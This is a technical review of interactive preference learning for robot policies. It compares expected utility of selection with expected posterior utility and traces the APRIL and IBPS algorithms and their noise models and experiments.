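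In the example, step 2 can start from the weakest pair, {b, u*}. If the expert picks b, she values the second state, so the best option is c. If she picks u*, the best option is a. Replacing b with c and u* with a gives {c, a}, whose EUS of 0.9 equals the EPU of the original pair.

The converse doesn't hold. {b, u*} is as informative as any pair but has the lowest EUS in the table. A learner that maximized EPU could choose it. If the expert then stopped watching after that question, the best option she had seen would be worth 0.55 on average.

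Viappiani and Boutilier proved the result for sets of any size and for utility functions besides weighted sums. They also extended it to some kinds of wrong answer. Akrour and colleagues later derived a version for their own model of the expert's mistakes.

For a single question with error-free answers, the same pair of options is best both to recommend and to ask about. Viappiani and Boutilier subtitled their 2011 summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, with the claim that there is no exploration/exploitation trade-off. The 2011 robot learner instead used α to balance recommending something good against asking something informative.

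This works because EUS already accounts for what the learner doesn't know. In RiverSwim, the policies that reached states 5 and 6 tied when the learner gave the unvisited state 6 a weight of zero. If the learner instead considers weights of +1 and −1 equally likely for that state, the two policies still have the same expected utility. But an expert who compares them will choose the new one only when the weight is positive, so showing both raises the expected utility of her choice by ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5.

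The same calculation links EUS to expected improvement. The EUS of {x, u*} can be written as

EUS({x, u*}) = EU(u*) + E[ max(0, w·x − w·u*) ]

The first term is the same for every x, so the learner only has to find the x with the largest average improvement over u*. Brochu and colleagues measured improvement over a fixed number, the highest predicted value, but here it is measured over the utility of u*, which is also uncertain.

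### What the equality saves

Calculating the EUS of a pair requires only an average over the belief, while EPU also requires finding the best option after each possible answer. With n options, checking every pair exactly takes time proportional to n² for EUS and n³ for EPU.

Viappiani and Boutilier timed both searches on two sets of products. With 187 products, EPU took 1,815 seconds and EUS took 405. With 506 products, EPU took two weeks and EUS two days.

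The saving matters more for robots, which have no product list to look through. Finding the best option after an answer means finding the best policy for a new set of weights, which is a control problem. As Akrour and colleagues pointed out in 2013, EUS avoids solving two control problems for every pair the learner considers. In the 2011 maze, the robot tried 70 candidates before each demonstration. Evaluating all of them by EPU would have required another 140 policy searches.

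Two days is still too long for a customer to wait, so Viappiani and Boutilier also tested faster searches. One of them, query iteration, applies step 2 of the proof repeatedly. It replaces each option in a pair with the option that would be best if the customer chose the original one, and repeats this until the EUS stops rising. This took 0.05 seconds for the 506 products. However, query iteration can stop at a pair that isn't the best, and it only guarantees a pair with at least 50% of the highest EUS.

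### Choosing one option at a time

A greedy search has a stronger guarantee. It first picks the option with the highest expected utility, then the second option that gives the pair the highest EUS. The resulting pair has at least 75% of the highest possible EUS and of the highest possible EPU.

The figure of 75% comes from closing half the gap to the optimum twice. Let {p, q} be the pair with the highest EUS. If utilities are never negative, the larger of w·p and w·q is at most their sum, so p or q has an expected utility of at least half the optimum. The first pick does at least as well. After that pick, the improvements from adding p alone and q alone sum to at least the remaining gap, so the better of the two closes at least half of it and brings the total to at least three quarters.

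The guarantee requires error-free answers, an exact search at each of the two steps, and non-negative utilities. Adding a constant to every utility can make them all non-negative, but the 75% then applies to the shifted utilities, which is a weaker guarantee.

Greedy pairs can be much better than the guarantee. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five options and a belief spread evenly over a continuous range of weights. The greedy pair has an EUS of 0.662, about 98% of the best pair's 0.674.

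The robot work does something similar to a greedy search, but u* is always the first member of the pair. The expert has already seen u*, so she watches only one new run per question, and the learner searches for only one policy. In the example, the best partner for u* is c, which gives an EUS of 0.75 instead of the 0.9 available from {a, c}. Both pairs give the learner the same information. The EUS is lower with u* because an expert who values the first state has to make do with u*, worth 0.6, until the next demonstration.

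Keeping u* in the pair also undermines the proof, because step 2 may need to replace u*. With one option fixed, the pair with the highest EUS may not be the most informative question. In the five-option example, if the pair must include the third option, adding the fourth gives the highest EUS but adding the fifth gives the highest EPU, though the EPUs differ only slightly (0.669 with the fourth and 0.673 with the fifth).

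In their 2013 paper, Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that always including u* loses optimality and cite the 75% guarantee as partial justification. They argue that u* should have a high expected utility because every weight vector consistent with error-free answers ranks it above all other demonstrations so far. But the guarantee requires the option with the highest expected utility of everything the robot could do, and u* is only the best of what the expert has seen. Their model also allows negative weights and therefore negative utilities, so the guarantee makes their choice plausible but doesn't strictly apply to it.

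### A good behaviour or an accurate score

The aim throughout is to find something the person likes, which is easier than learning her whole utility function. Akrour and colleagues (2012) describe an accurate estimate of the policy return as only a means to a competent policy.

Many methods for choosing questions aim to narrow down the candidate hypotheses as quickly as possible. Here the candidates are weight vectors, and the ideal question for such a method would eliminate half of them. Every pair in the table does this, leaving one weight vector out of two, so a learner that only counted eliminated vectors would have no reason to prefer {a, c} to {b, u*}.

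Some differences between weight vectors also don't change which behaviour is best. Suppose the learner knew that w was either (1, 0) or (0.8, 0.2). Behaviour a is the best of the four in both cases, so finding out which vector was correct would add nothing to the EPU.

The drawback is that the learned score may be accurate only for behaviours close to the best ones. Brochu and colleagues accept this, arguing that when questions are scarce, a model that fits well around the maximum is more useful than one that fits better overall. That seems right for a robot that has to learn one task. The drawback matters more if someone later reuses the score on a robot with a different controller, which could visit states that the expert's comparisons never covered.

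### Only one question ahead

Both EUS and EPU assume that the learner will ask one more question and then act. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (2014) proves that, under this assumption, asking someone to choose the best of several options has at least as high an expected value of information as any other kind of question with the same number of possible answers.

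A robot learner asks many questions, and looking only one step ahead can undervalue a question whose answer is useless until the learner has asked another. Boutilier (2002) had already made this objection in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, where he treated the whole series of questions as one planning problem.

Suppose there are four equally likely value systems. The robot has four specialised behaviours, each worth 1 under its own value system and 0 under the other three. A safe behaviour is worth 0.7 under all four systems. Two broad behaviours are each worth 0.6 under two systems (1 and 2 for the first, 3 and 4 for the second) and 0 under the other two.

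The pair with the highest EUS contains the safe behaviour and any specialised one. Its EUS is ¼ · 1 + ¾ · 0.7 = 0.775. If the expert picks the safe behaviour, the best second question pairs it with another specialised one. After two questions, the expected utility is 0.85.

Comparing the two broad behaviours narrows four value systems down to two, but a specialised behaviour is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the learner would still recommend the safe one at 0.7. A second question, comparing the two remaining specialised behaviours, identifies the expert's value system exactly and raises the utility to 1. A learner that maximizes EUS at each step never finds this plan, because the first question has an EPU of 0.7, no better than asking nothing.

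## 2012: APRIL and the active choice of the next demonstration

APRIL, short for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning, adapts EUS to robots. It keeps the behavioural representation and the support vector machine from 2011, but changes what the expert is asked and how the learner picks the next demonstration.

The choice matters because the expert can only react to what she sees. In *Direct Value Learning*, Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues, including Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, point out that an expert who sees too narrow a sample of behaviour has no chance to teach her preferences.

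### One comparison per demonstration

In 2011 the expert placed each new demonstration in a ranking of all the earlier ones. In APRIL she only says whether it beats the best one so far, u*. This comparison is easier to make, and she has to remember one earlier demonstration instead of dozens.

Comparing each demonstration only with the best so far also gives the learner much less information than a full ranking. Ranking 39 demonstrations, the average number needed in the 2011 maze, provides up to 154 bits, while 38 comparisons with the best so far provide at most 38. Query counts from the two years are therefore not directly comparable. Akrour and colleagues describe the 2011 expert as if she had also compared each run only with the best one, which understates how much information the earlier algorithm received.

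Each answer also covers a whole run, although the expert may have reacted to only part of it. Akrour and colleagues left finding that part to later work.

### Utility on one space, search on another

Brochu's image program and Viappiani and Boutilier's recommender each search the space they score. The robot learner scores the behavioural representation u but searches over the policy parameters θ. Running the policy in the robot's environment maps θ to u, and this map can be written Φ.

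The learner can't invert Φ to find a policy for the u with the highest EUS, because that would require a model of the robot and its surroundings that maps behaviour back to network weights. Φ isn't smooth either. Akrour and colleagues compare this with kernel methods, which also learn in a second space but map to it smoothly.

Φ is also noisy, because the same policy produces a different u each time the robot runs it. APRIL handles all of this by running a candidate policy, scoring the resulting trajectories and averaging the scores, so it only uses Φ in the forward direction. The expert then sees a new run of the chosen policy, which may be less informative to the learner than the runs APRIL scored, as Akrour and colleagues acknowledged a year later. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, adds that a learner choosing among policies instead of trajectories can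 only maximize a lower bound on EUS.

### Splitting the version space

The version space W is the set of all weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. The length of w doesn't affect which of two trajectories scores higher, so we can picture W as a region on the surface of a sphere. Each answer rules out one half of the sphere.

In 2011 the learner worked with a single w from this region, one that gave every unvisited state a weight of zero. APRIL takes the whole region into account. A candidate trajectory u splits W into two parts:

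- W⁺, where w·u > w·u*, so the candidate would win the comparison
- W⁻, where u* would stay in first place

The EUS of showing u alongside u* is then

EUS(u) = P(W⁺) · E[w·u | W⁺] + P(W⁻) · E[w·u* | W⁻]

Because utility is a weighted sum, the average of w·u over W⁺ equals the dot product of u and the average w in W⁺, which is the centre of mass of W⁺. The learner therefore needs only the two centres of mass and the two probabilities, and doesn't have to examine every weight vector.

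Even these are hard to compute when u has many coordinates. One can draw weight vectors at random and keep those that agree with the archive. But if each answer removes half of the region, only about one vector in a million agrees with all of the first 20 answers, so keeping 10,000 would take about ten billion draws.

### Two approximations

APRIL replaces each centre of mass with the solution of a support vector machine problem. The learner obtains w⁺ by adding the constraint "u beats u*" to those in the archive and solving the problem again, and w⁻ by adding the opposite constraint instead. The solution lies as far as possible from the nearest constraint, so it is roughly the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. This centre is close to the centre of mass in a compact region but can be far from it in a long, thin one.

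The probabilities come from the same two problems. Let F(w) be the value of the objective at the solution, ½‖w‖² plus the penalty for slack. APRIL weights each part by 1/F, which gives the approximate expected utility of selection (AEUS):

AEUS(u) = (1/F(w⁺)) · (w⁺·u) + (1/F(w⁻)) · (w⁻·u*)

For a policy, the learner averages this over the trajectories that the policy produces.

The reason for using 1/F is easier to see when there is no slack, so that F = ½‖w‖². Every constraint requires a gap of at least 1, so if ŵ is w rescaled to length 1, the gap along ŵ is at least m = 1/‖w‖, which is the margin. Each term of AEUS then becomes

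(w·v) / F(w) = 2(w·v) / ‖w‖² = 2m · (ŵ·v)

where v is u in the first term and u* in the second. So each term is the utility along a unit direction, multiplied by twice the margin. The margin stands in for the probability, on the reasoning that a part of W with room for a larger ball probably contains more weight vectors.

In the RiverSwim example, AEUS needs no diversity bonus to break the tie between the policies that reach states 5 and 6. For the policy that reaches state 6, w⁺ gives that unvisited state a weight of +1 and w⁻ gives it −1. This policy scores 3/1.25 + 2/1.25 = 4.0, and the other five behaviours score at most 3.1.

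### What the margins distort

Two probabilities must add up to one, but the two margin weights need not. Suppose a robot divides its time among three states, and the learner knows that the third is worth nothing, so that u only needs the shares of the first two. The expert has seen (0, 0) and u* = (0.5, 0), and preferred u*. Every direction with w₁ > 0 is still possible, and all are equally likely. The table compares three candidates for the next demonstration:

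| Candidate u | Chance of beating u* | Exact EUS | Weight on W⁺ | Weight on W⁻ | AEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 50% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0.2) | 12% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The first two candidates split the version space into the same halves, so their four weights should all be 0.5. But the second candidate is nearly identical to u*. Only a very long w can create a gap of 1 between two trajectories that similar, so both margins shrink and the score drops sharply. The third candidate will probably lose to u*, yet it scores nine times as high as the second. Even (0, 0), which the expert has already rejected, would score 0.50.

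AEUS still puts the best candidate first here, and its bias against near-copies may help, since a person can hardly tell them apart. But the bias is an unintended effect of the approximation, and it means AEUS can rank candidates differently from EUS. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantees Viappiani and Boutilier proved for EUS no longer apply, and they left analysis of the approximation's quality to future work.

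Each trajectory also requires solving two support vector machine problems, so a candidate averaged over 11 trajectories requires solving 22. To reduce this computation, Akrour and colleagues suggest statistical races, which stop testing a candidate once it is clearly behind.

### A synthetic test of the criterion

Akrour and colleagues first tested AEUS without a robot. They drew a hidden weight vector at random from the unit sphere, and drew 1,000 points to represent trajectories. The absolute values of each point's coordinates added up to one, as time shares do. In each round, the learner picked the point with the highest AEUS, and a simulated expert compared it with the best point so far. They measured success by the true utility of the best point. They repeated the test in 10, 20, 50 and 100 dimensions and averaged each result over 101 runs.

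They compared AEUS with three alternatives. One estimated EUS directly from 10,000 weight vectors sampled from the version space, another chose points at random, and the third, Max-Coord, always showed the remaining point with the largest single coordinate.

AEUS performed much like the sampled EUS, though the difference between them grew gradually with the number of dimensions. Akrour and colleagues explain that in high dimensions, the centre of the largest ball approximates the centre of mass less accurately, and a fixed sample of 10,000 vectors covers the space less well. Because both methods lose accuracy, the test can't show how far AEUS is from the exact EUS in 100 dimensions.

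Max-Coord did surprisingly well in the early rounds, particularly in 10 dimensions, probably because a weighted sum over such points is largest at a corner, where a single coordinate makes up the whole total. It got worse in 100 dimensions, where there are many more corners to try. Random choice caught up as the number of dimensions increased, so active choice had the smallest advantage in the setting most like a robot with many sensorimotor states.

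The test also leaves out the hardest part of the robot problem, because the learner can show any of the 1,000 points without having to find a policy that produces it. The distortion in the table would rarely arise in this test, since 1,000 random points include few near-copies. It would probably arise more often in a policy search that works by small changes.

### Cancer treatment and the mountain car

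Both control problems are simulated, and each has a state of two numbers. The policies are neural networks with one hidden layer, and all results are averages over 101 runs.

In the cancer problem, which Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues had used in 2011, the policy sets a patient's monthly drug dose, between 0 and 1, for a year. The state consists of the tumour size, initially 1.3, and the toxicity, initially 0. A dose of 1 takes 0.6 off the tumour and adds 0.6 to the toxicity, while a dose of 0 does the reverse. Each quantity also grows with the other, and the patient may die. The simulated expert prefers the run that ends with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. While there is a tumour, the direct effects of the dose cancel out in that sum, so a good policy has to time its doses well. For instance, it can cut the dose once the tumour is gone to reduce toxicity. The network has 397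 parameters.

In the mountain car problem, a car in a valley must build up momentum to reach the top of a hill because its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The simulated expert prefers the run that reaches the top sooner or, if neither does within 1,000 time steps, the one that gets closer. This network has 37 parameters.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning and with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that searches the policy parameters without a learned score:

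| Problem | Inverse reinforcement learning | APRIL | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | optimal policy in iteration 2 | caught up after 15 comparisons | far from the target, worse with noise |
| Mountain car | optimal policy after 7 iterations on average | caught up after 15 comparisons | never caught up in the rounds tested |

The first two columns count different things. Inverse reinforcement learning started from an expert's trajectory, and its iterations were computation that required no further answers. APRIL started without an example and received at most 15 one-bit judgements. Its result shows that 15 judgements from an error-free program could replace an expert's trajectory on these tasks. This is a considerable advantage where nobody can provide such a trajectory, but no advantage where somebody easily can.

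The difference between 2 and 7 iterations reflects how well the features fit each task. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the cancer problem was easy for inverse reinforcement learning because a well-treated patient spends a lot of time in one recognisable state, with no tumour and no toxicity. The mountain car task has no such state, because the run stops at the top and the top never appears in the run's description, so the reward has to be expressed through negative weights on all the other states.

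CMA-ES was a weak baseline with so few demonstrations. At its default settings, it draws 14 candidates per generation for 37 parameters and 21 for 397, so fifteen demonstrations cover about one generation and leave it almost no opportunity to adapt.

A more serious gap is that the comparison leaves out the 2011 algorithm. Akrour and colleagues introduced AEUS to reduce the number of answers, but they didn't compare it with the diversity bonus on these two problems or test it on the 2011 maze. They also didn't run APRIL with randomly chosen policies, so only the synthetic test isolates the effect of active choice.

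### Wrong answers

APRIL does not model the expert's mistakes. In a footnote, Akrour and colleagues accept that real answers will probably contain errors, but argue that there are always few answers compared with the number of sensorimotor states, so some weight vector will fit them all and the version space won't be empty.

This is reasonable, because with 15 comparisons and several hundred states, there is usually a w that fits any pattern of answers, right or wrong. But for the same reason, the learner can't detect an error. A false answer removes the expert's true w from the version space, and the remaining candidates still fit every answer. The error can't show up as a cycle either, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the expert compares each new demonstration only with the current best.

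The slack variables help little, because violating a constraint does not improve the objective when a w of moderate length can satisfy them all. The experiments also set the penalty C to 100, compared with 1 in 2011, which penalizes violations even more heavily.

A mistake can also put a worse run in first place. Later demonstrations then only have to beat that run, and the expert is never asked about the former best again.

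The cancer experiments add noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, to the patient's tumour size and toxicity, but not to the expert's judgement. A poor policy can win a comparison through a lucky run, which gives the learner some misleading evidence about the policies. The expert still ranks the two runs correctly every time, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well APRIL works when a person ranks runs wrongly.

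Akrour and colleagues found that they could not ignore such errors when they tried APRIL on a physical robot, and in 2013 they wrote that the assumption of error-free answers hardly holds in that setting. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) report in *PB²* that existing methods still perform substantially worse when evaluators make errors on similar trajectories.

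## 2013: Modelling the expert's mistakes

Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS), which Akrour and colleagues introduced in 2013, replaces APRIL's support vector machine with a belief over w like Viappiani and Boutilier's. APRIL removes every weight vector that is inconsistent with an answer, whereas IBPS usually keeps such vectors and lowers their probability. The size of the reduction depends on how easy the comparison should have been for the expert.

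### A threshold for easy comparisons

The preference margin z is the difference in true utility between two demonstrations, z = w*·(u − u′), where w* is the expert's true weight vector. All weight vectors in IBPS have length 1. The model of the expert's answers has a single parameter, a threshold δ. If the margin is larger than δ, she always picks the better demonstration. If it is smaller, the probability that she prefers u is

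P(u preferred | w*, δ) = 1/2 + z/(2δ)

With δ = 0.4, for example, the expert picks the better run 62.5% of the time at a margin of 0.1 and 75% at 0.2. At margins of 0.4 or more, she makes no errors. This pattern matches the mistakes Akrour and colleagues expected near the start and end of a session.

The learner doesn't know δ. It assumes that δ lies between 0 and a noise bound M, with every value equally likely, and averages over all of them. For a positive margin z below M, the average has two parts:

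- If δ is below z, the right answer is certain. These thresholds contribute z to the integral.
- If δ is between z and M, the right answer has probability 1/2 + z/(2δ). These thresholds contribute (M − z)/2 + (z/2)·log(M/z), where log is the natural logarithm.

Adding the two parts and dividing by M gives

P(u preferred | w*) = 1/2 + (z/2M)·(1 + log(M/|z|))

The same formula holds for negative margins. Beyond M in either direction, the probability is exactly 1 or 0.

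At a margin of 0.1, the expert gives the right answer with probability 0.665 if M is 1 and 0.883 if M is 0.25. Suppose one candidate weight vector scores u higher than u′ by 0.1 and another scores u′ higher by 0.1. When the expert picks u, the odds of the first vector over the second rise by a factor of about 2 (0.665/0.335) if M is 1 and 7.6 if M is 0.25. Three such answers multiply the odds by about 8 if M is 1 and about 430 if M is 0.25.

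Akrour and colleagues consider M more intuitive than the parameters of other noise models because it is in the same unit as utility. If the behavioural representation consists of shares of time that add up to one, the utilities of two runs can differ by at most √2 (about 1.41). Setting M to half of that maximum means assuming that the expert never errs when the utilities differ by more than M.

However, that largest difference depends on what she values. If she cares about a single state, the margin is at most 1. If she likes half of 16 states and dislikes the other half equally, her weights are all +¼ or −¼ and the margin is at most 0.5. Under the model with an M of 0.71, she might then get even her easiest comparison wrong.

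### Why the threshold changes with every answer

Akrour and colleagues considered giving the expert one fixed threshold for the whole session, but chose to draw a new one for each answer. With a fixed threshold, one gross mistake could prevent the learner from identifying preferences that are otherwise consistent. The true w would remain possible only if δ were at least as large as the margin of that mistake, and the same δ would then apply to all the expert's other answers. Otherwise, the learner would have to accept a wrong w under which the mistake looks correct.

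Using a new threshold for each answer limits how much a mistake affects the interpretation of the other answers. It also allows for an expert who changes her mind or comes to understand the task better, and Akrour and colleagues added in 2014 that several people might take turns. However, the learner may take longer to identify a consistent expert's preferences.

Separate thresholds also keep the mathematics simple. The learner starts with all directions of w equally likely, and each answer contributes one factor:

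p(w | answers) ∝ P(answer 1 | w) · P(answer 2 | w) · …

If the answers shared a threshold δ, the learner would have to integrate the whole product over δ instead of averaging over δ separately in each factor.

The drawback is that the learner never estimates how reliable its expert is. M stays fixed and every threshold is independent of the previous ones, so after thirty correct answers the learner gives the next answer no more weight than it gave the first at the same margin. The model can infer that a particular answer was probably wrong, but not that this expert is unusually careful, so Akrour and colleagues overstate what it does when they describe IBPS as gradually modelling the expert's competence.

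It also can't distinguish competence from consistency, as the 2014 paper acknowledges. If an expert consistently prefers behaviour that doesn't serve her own goal, the learner treats her as perfectly competent.

According to Akrour and colleagues' companion paper on on-board training, the learner records the answer "neither" as two contradictory answers, one in each direction, and multiplies their probabilities. The product is largest when the margin is zero, so the belief shifts towards weight vectors that value the two runs equally. With M = 0.5, the product falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.18 at a margin of 0.1.

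### Keeping the belief as weighted samples

To choose a demonstration, the learner has to average over all possible weight vectors, and there is no convenient formula for that average. So it draws a large sample of vectors from the unit sphere and starts each with the same probability. After every answer, it multiplies each vector's probability by P(answer | w) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It then estimates EUS as a weighted average over the sample.

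As answers accumulate, a few vectors end up with most of the probability. The learner monitors this with the effective sample size, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of vector i. This equals the number of vectors when all are equally probable, and 1 when a single vector has all the probability.

When M is smaller, the learner draws stronger conclusions from each answer, so the effective sample size shrinks faster. Suppose the sample has 10,000 vectors, half of which put u ahead by 0.1 and half u′ by the same margin. One answer reduces the effective sample size to about 9,000 if M is 1 and about 6,300 if M is 0.25. If every later answer split the sample in the same way, independently of the earlier ones, the size would fall below 2,000 after 16 answers with M = 1 and after only 4 with M = 0.25.

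When the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of the total, the learner draws a new sample by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time in more probable regions. At each step, the learner picks a random vector near the current one and rescales it to length 1. It moves to the new vector if that vector is more probable given all the answers. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new vector's probability divided by the current one's. In their grid-world study, Akrour and colleagues used 10,000 vectors, resampled when the effective sample size fell below 2,000, and ran the walk for five million steps. All vectors in the new sample start with equal probabilities, which only later answers change.

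### What errors do to the choice of question

The earlier example with two sensorimotor states and the behaviours u*, a, b and c shows how errors affect EUS and EPU. Without errors, every pair listed there had an EPU of 0.9. With the IBPS model and M = 1, the values are:

| Pair shown | Margin | Chance of a right answer | EUS without errors | EUS with errors | EPU with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
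| {b, u*} | 0.1 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| {a, u*} | 0.3 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| {c, u*} | 0.5 | 92% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| {a, c} | 0.8 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The pairs no longer give the learner the same information. A comparison between nearly identical runs is now a poor question because the answer is unreliable, and the best question is the one the expert finds easiest. Keeping u* in the pair now also lowers the EPU, from 0.89 for {a, c} to 0.84 for {c, u*}.

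The loss in EUS has an upper limit. An expert who errs at margin z ends up with an option worth z less, so her average loss is z·(1 − P(z)), where P(z) is the probability of a right answer. Small margins cause frequent errors that cost little, and large margins cause costly errors that rarely happen. The average loss is greatest at a margin of about 0.285M, where she errs 18% of the time, and its value there is about M/19.64. For any pair, therefore,

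EUS without errors − M/19.64 ≤ EUS with errors ≤ EUS without errors

In the table, {a, u*} has a margin of 0.3 and loses 0.0508, almost exactly the maximum of 0.0509 for M = 1.

The bound also implies that, with errors, the highest EUS is within M/19.64 of the highest EPU. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the two are equal without errors. Adding errors lowers the highest EUS by at most M/19.64 and can't raise the highest EPU. One sentence in the 2013 paper reverses the inequality between EUS and EPU, but it is correct in the theorem and its proof. Viappiani and Boutilier had already given worst-case guarantees for two other noise models, one with a constant error rate.

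IBPS can therefore search for a policy using the simpler error-free EUS, as long as it computes EUS from a belief that allows for errors. With M = 0.5, a pair chosen this way has an EPU at most 0.025 below the maximum.

That guarantee applies when both behaviours in the pair can be chosen from everything the robot could do, but the robot always includes u* in the pair. The guarantee is also less useful when the candidates are all similar. If the best and worst questions differ by only 0.02 in EPU, a guarantee of 0.025 doesn't help choose between them.

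### Errors the model rules out

The IBPS model assumes that the expert never makes an error at a margin above M. If she does, the learner sets the probability of her true w to zero and, as with APRIL, cannot restore it from later answers.

The two noise models that other researchers commonly used don't have this cutoff. The Gaussian model adds a normally distributed error to the margin before the expert answers. Under the Luce–Shepard model, the probability of preferring u is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where a higher temperature T means more errors. The table compares all three after adjusting the Gaussian and Luce–Shepard models to give the same error rate as IBPS at a margin of 0.1:

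| Margin | IBPS with M = 0.25 | Gaussian | Luce–Shepard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0 | about 1 in 800 million | 0.004% |

Akrour and colleagues call their curve very similar to the Gaussian one, which is true up to a margin of 0.2. The difference matters when right answers have to outweigh a wrong one. Under Luce–Shepard, three right answers at a margin of 0.1 cancel one wrong answer at 0.3. The Gaussian model requires five, and under IBPS no number of right answers is enough.

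In the e-puck test, the expert answered by triggering sensors on the robot, and could easily make a gross error by triggering the wrong one, however different the two runs were. Losing the true w doesn't necessarily ruin the training, because another vector may favour the same best behaviour. But under every surviving vector, the better run must score either lower than the worse one or at most M higher.

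If M were raised to √2, the expert could make an error at any margin below the maximum. A correct answer at a margin of 0.1 would then multiply the odds by only 1.7, so shifting the belief as far as with M = 0.25 would take nearly four times as many answers.

Another remedy is to assume that some answers are random whatever the margin. If one answer in ten were random, a wrong answer would always have a probability of at least 5%. A gross error would then shift the odds against the true w by a factor of at most 19. With M = 0.25, two right answers at a margin of 0.1 would more than offset that shift. Akrour noted in 2024 that Christiano and colleagues had combined constant noise of this kind with the Bradley–Terry model in 2017. Akrour describes that model, the two-option form of Luce–Shepard, as the most common choice.

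### The docking test on a real robot

The e-puck test gave the learner much more prepared information than the 2011 experiments. Akrour and colleagues defined the 16 states by hand from the robot's camera, which takes four 52 × 39 pixel images a second. Fifteen of the states combine five distances to the other robot's lights with three directions, and the sixteenth means that the lights are out of sight. The robot has five macro-actions: staying still, turning left and turning right, which each last one time step, and driving forwards and driving backwards, which each last three. A policy assigns one macro-action to each state, so there are 5¹⁶ policies, or about 150 billion.

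The learner also received a transition matrix, a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. With this table, the learner could compute the best policy for any w without running the robot, so showing demonstrations took up nearly all of the session. Such a model might not be available in the swarm setting that motivated the work.

The behavioural representation used discounted visits instead of plain shares of time. Akrour and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and rescaled each description so that it summed to one. The second half of an 80-step run therefore accounts for only about 11% of its description, although the expert watches the whole run. M was 0.5, and the learner used 50,000 sampled weight vectors without resampling.

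In all five runs, five answers were enough for the robot to find a policy that reached the goal. The companion paper plots the weights for three of these runs. The weights of the states between the start and the goal rose and later fell, as they did with the 2011 algorithm.

After the expert's one mistake, the learner gave the highest weight to the state with no lights in sight. It then favoured policies that lost sight of the other robot, until the expert's next answer corrected this. Recovering after one answer is about as fast as the model allows. With M = 0.5, a wrong answer at a margin of 0.2 shifts the odds between two opposed weight vectors by a factor of 7.6, and one right answer at the same margin shifts them back.

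The timing of the mistake is unclear. Both papers place it at the third answer and report recovery one step later, but they also use it to explain a drop in average performance after the fifth answer. An error that the learner had overcome by the fourth answer can't easily explain that drop. There may have been a second mistake, or the papers may number the answers inconsistently.

It is also hard to say how much the noise model contributed to the recovery, because Akrour and colleagues report no run in which a learner that assumes error-free answers faced the same mistake. Sebag and colleagues presented a similar control for active choice in a September 2013 talk. On the cancer problem, APRIL did significantly better than the same learner without active choice, a comparison missing from the 2012 paper.

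The authors, who knew how the learner worked, served as the experts. The companion paper also calls the task easy, because the robot can get from start to goal without losing sight of the lights. It compares the roughly six answers needed here with the 10 to 15 that APRIL needed on tasks such as the mountain car. But the tasks differ too much for the lower number to be evidence about the noise model.

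### A grid world without resampling

The companion paper includes a second experiment that went less well. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a grid of 25 states. It could step in any of four directions or stay still, and each attempted step failed half the time. Of two attempts, the simulated expert preferred the one that reached the goal sooner or, if neither did, the one that got closer. After 60 answers from the expert, the robot had learned to reach the goal in only 75% of the experiment's 41 runs.

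Akrour and colleagues blamed the sample of weight vectors, which was limited in size and never renewed. This is plausible, because if every answer cut the effective sample size as sharply as in the example with M = 0.25, even 50,000 vectors would be equivalent to only one after about 23 answers.

The expert's criterion may have added to the problem. The expert rewarded early arrival at the goal but never asked the robot to stay, so a run that reached the goal and left again could win. The robot stayed near its starting point in the first 15 rounds and was visiting the region around the goal more often by round 30, but then it went back to exploring the rest of the grid too much. Akrour and colleagues concluded that an expert has to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, as well as bad from very bad.

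### When the learner underrates its expert

The main study of the noise model used a similar grid, but with resampling and a simulated expert who made errors. The robot started in the centre and had to reach the top right corner. The expert's hidden utility was 1 at the goal and halved with each step away from it. She answered according to the IBPS model with a noise bound of M_E, while the learner assumed a bound of M_A. A higher M_E means a less competent expert, so the learner underrates her when M_A is above M_E. Akrour and colleagues tested six combinations of M_E and M_A, using values of 1, ½ and ¼, and averaged the results for each over 21 runs of 60 answers.

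The expert's actual competence had the greatest effect on learning speed. A learner that underrated a reliable expert (assuming M_A = 1 when M_E was ¼) did better than one that correctly judged a less reliable expert (M_A = M_E = ½).

The learner's assumption also changed how many errors the simulated expert made. With M_E fixed at ¼, she erred more often when the learner assumed it was 1 than when it assumed ¼. She didn't know what the learner assumed, so the difference must come from the questions it asked her.

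The hidden utilities show how this could happen. Suppose each description adds up to one, as in the e-puck test. Scaled to length 1, the expert's weights are about 0.75 for the goal, 0.38 for the states next to it, 0.047 for the centre and 0.023 for a state one step further away. The margin between a run spent in the centre and one spent a step further from the goal is only 0.023, and an expert with M_E = ¼ ranks them wrongly 34% of the time. The margin between a run spent at the goal and one spent next to it is 0.38, and she never ranks those two wrongly.

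A learner that assumes M_A = 1 changes its belief little after each answer, so it shows mediocre runs for longer. These runs differ little in utility, so the expert makes more errors when comparing them, which slows the learner further. A learner that assumes M_A = ¼ reaches good runs sooner and gets more reliable answers. Akrour and colleagues call this a cumulative advantage or disadvantage. On their poster, they put it from the expert's side and say that a faster learner gives her trajectories that are easier to rank.

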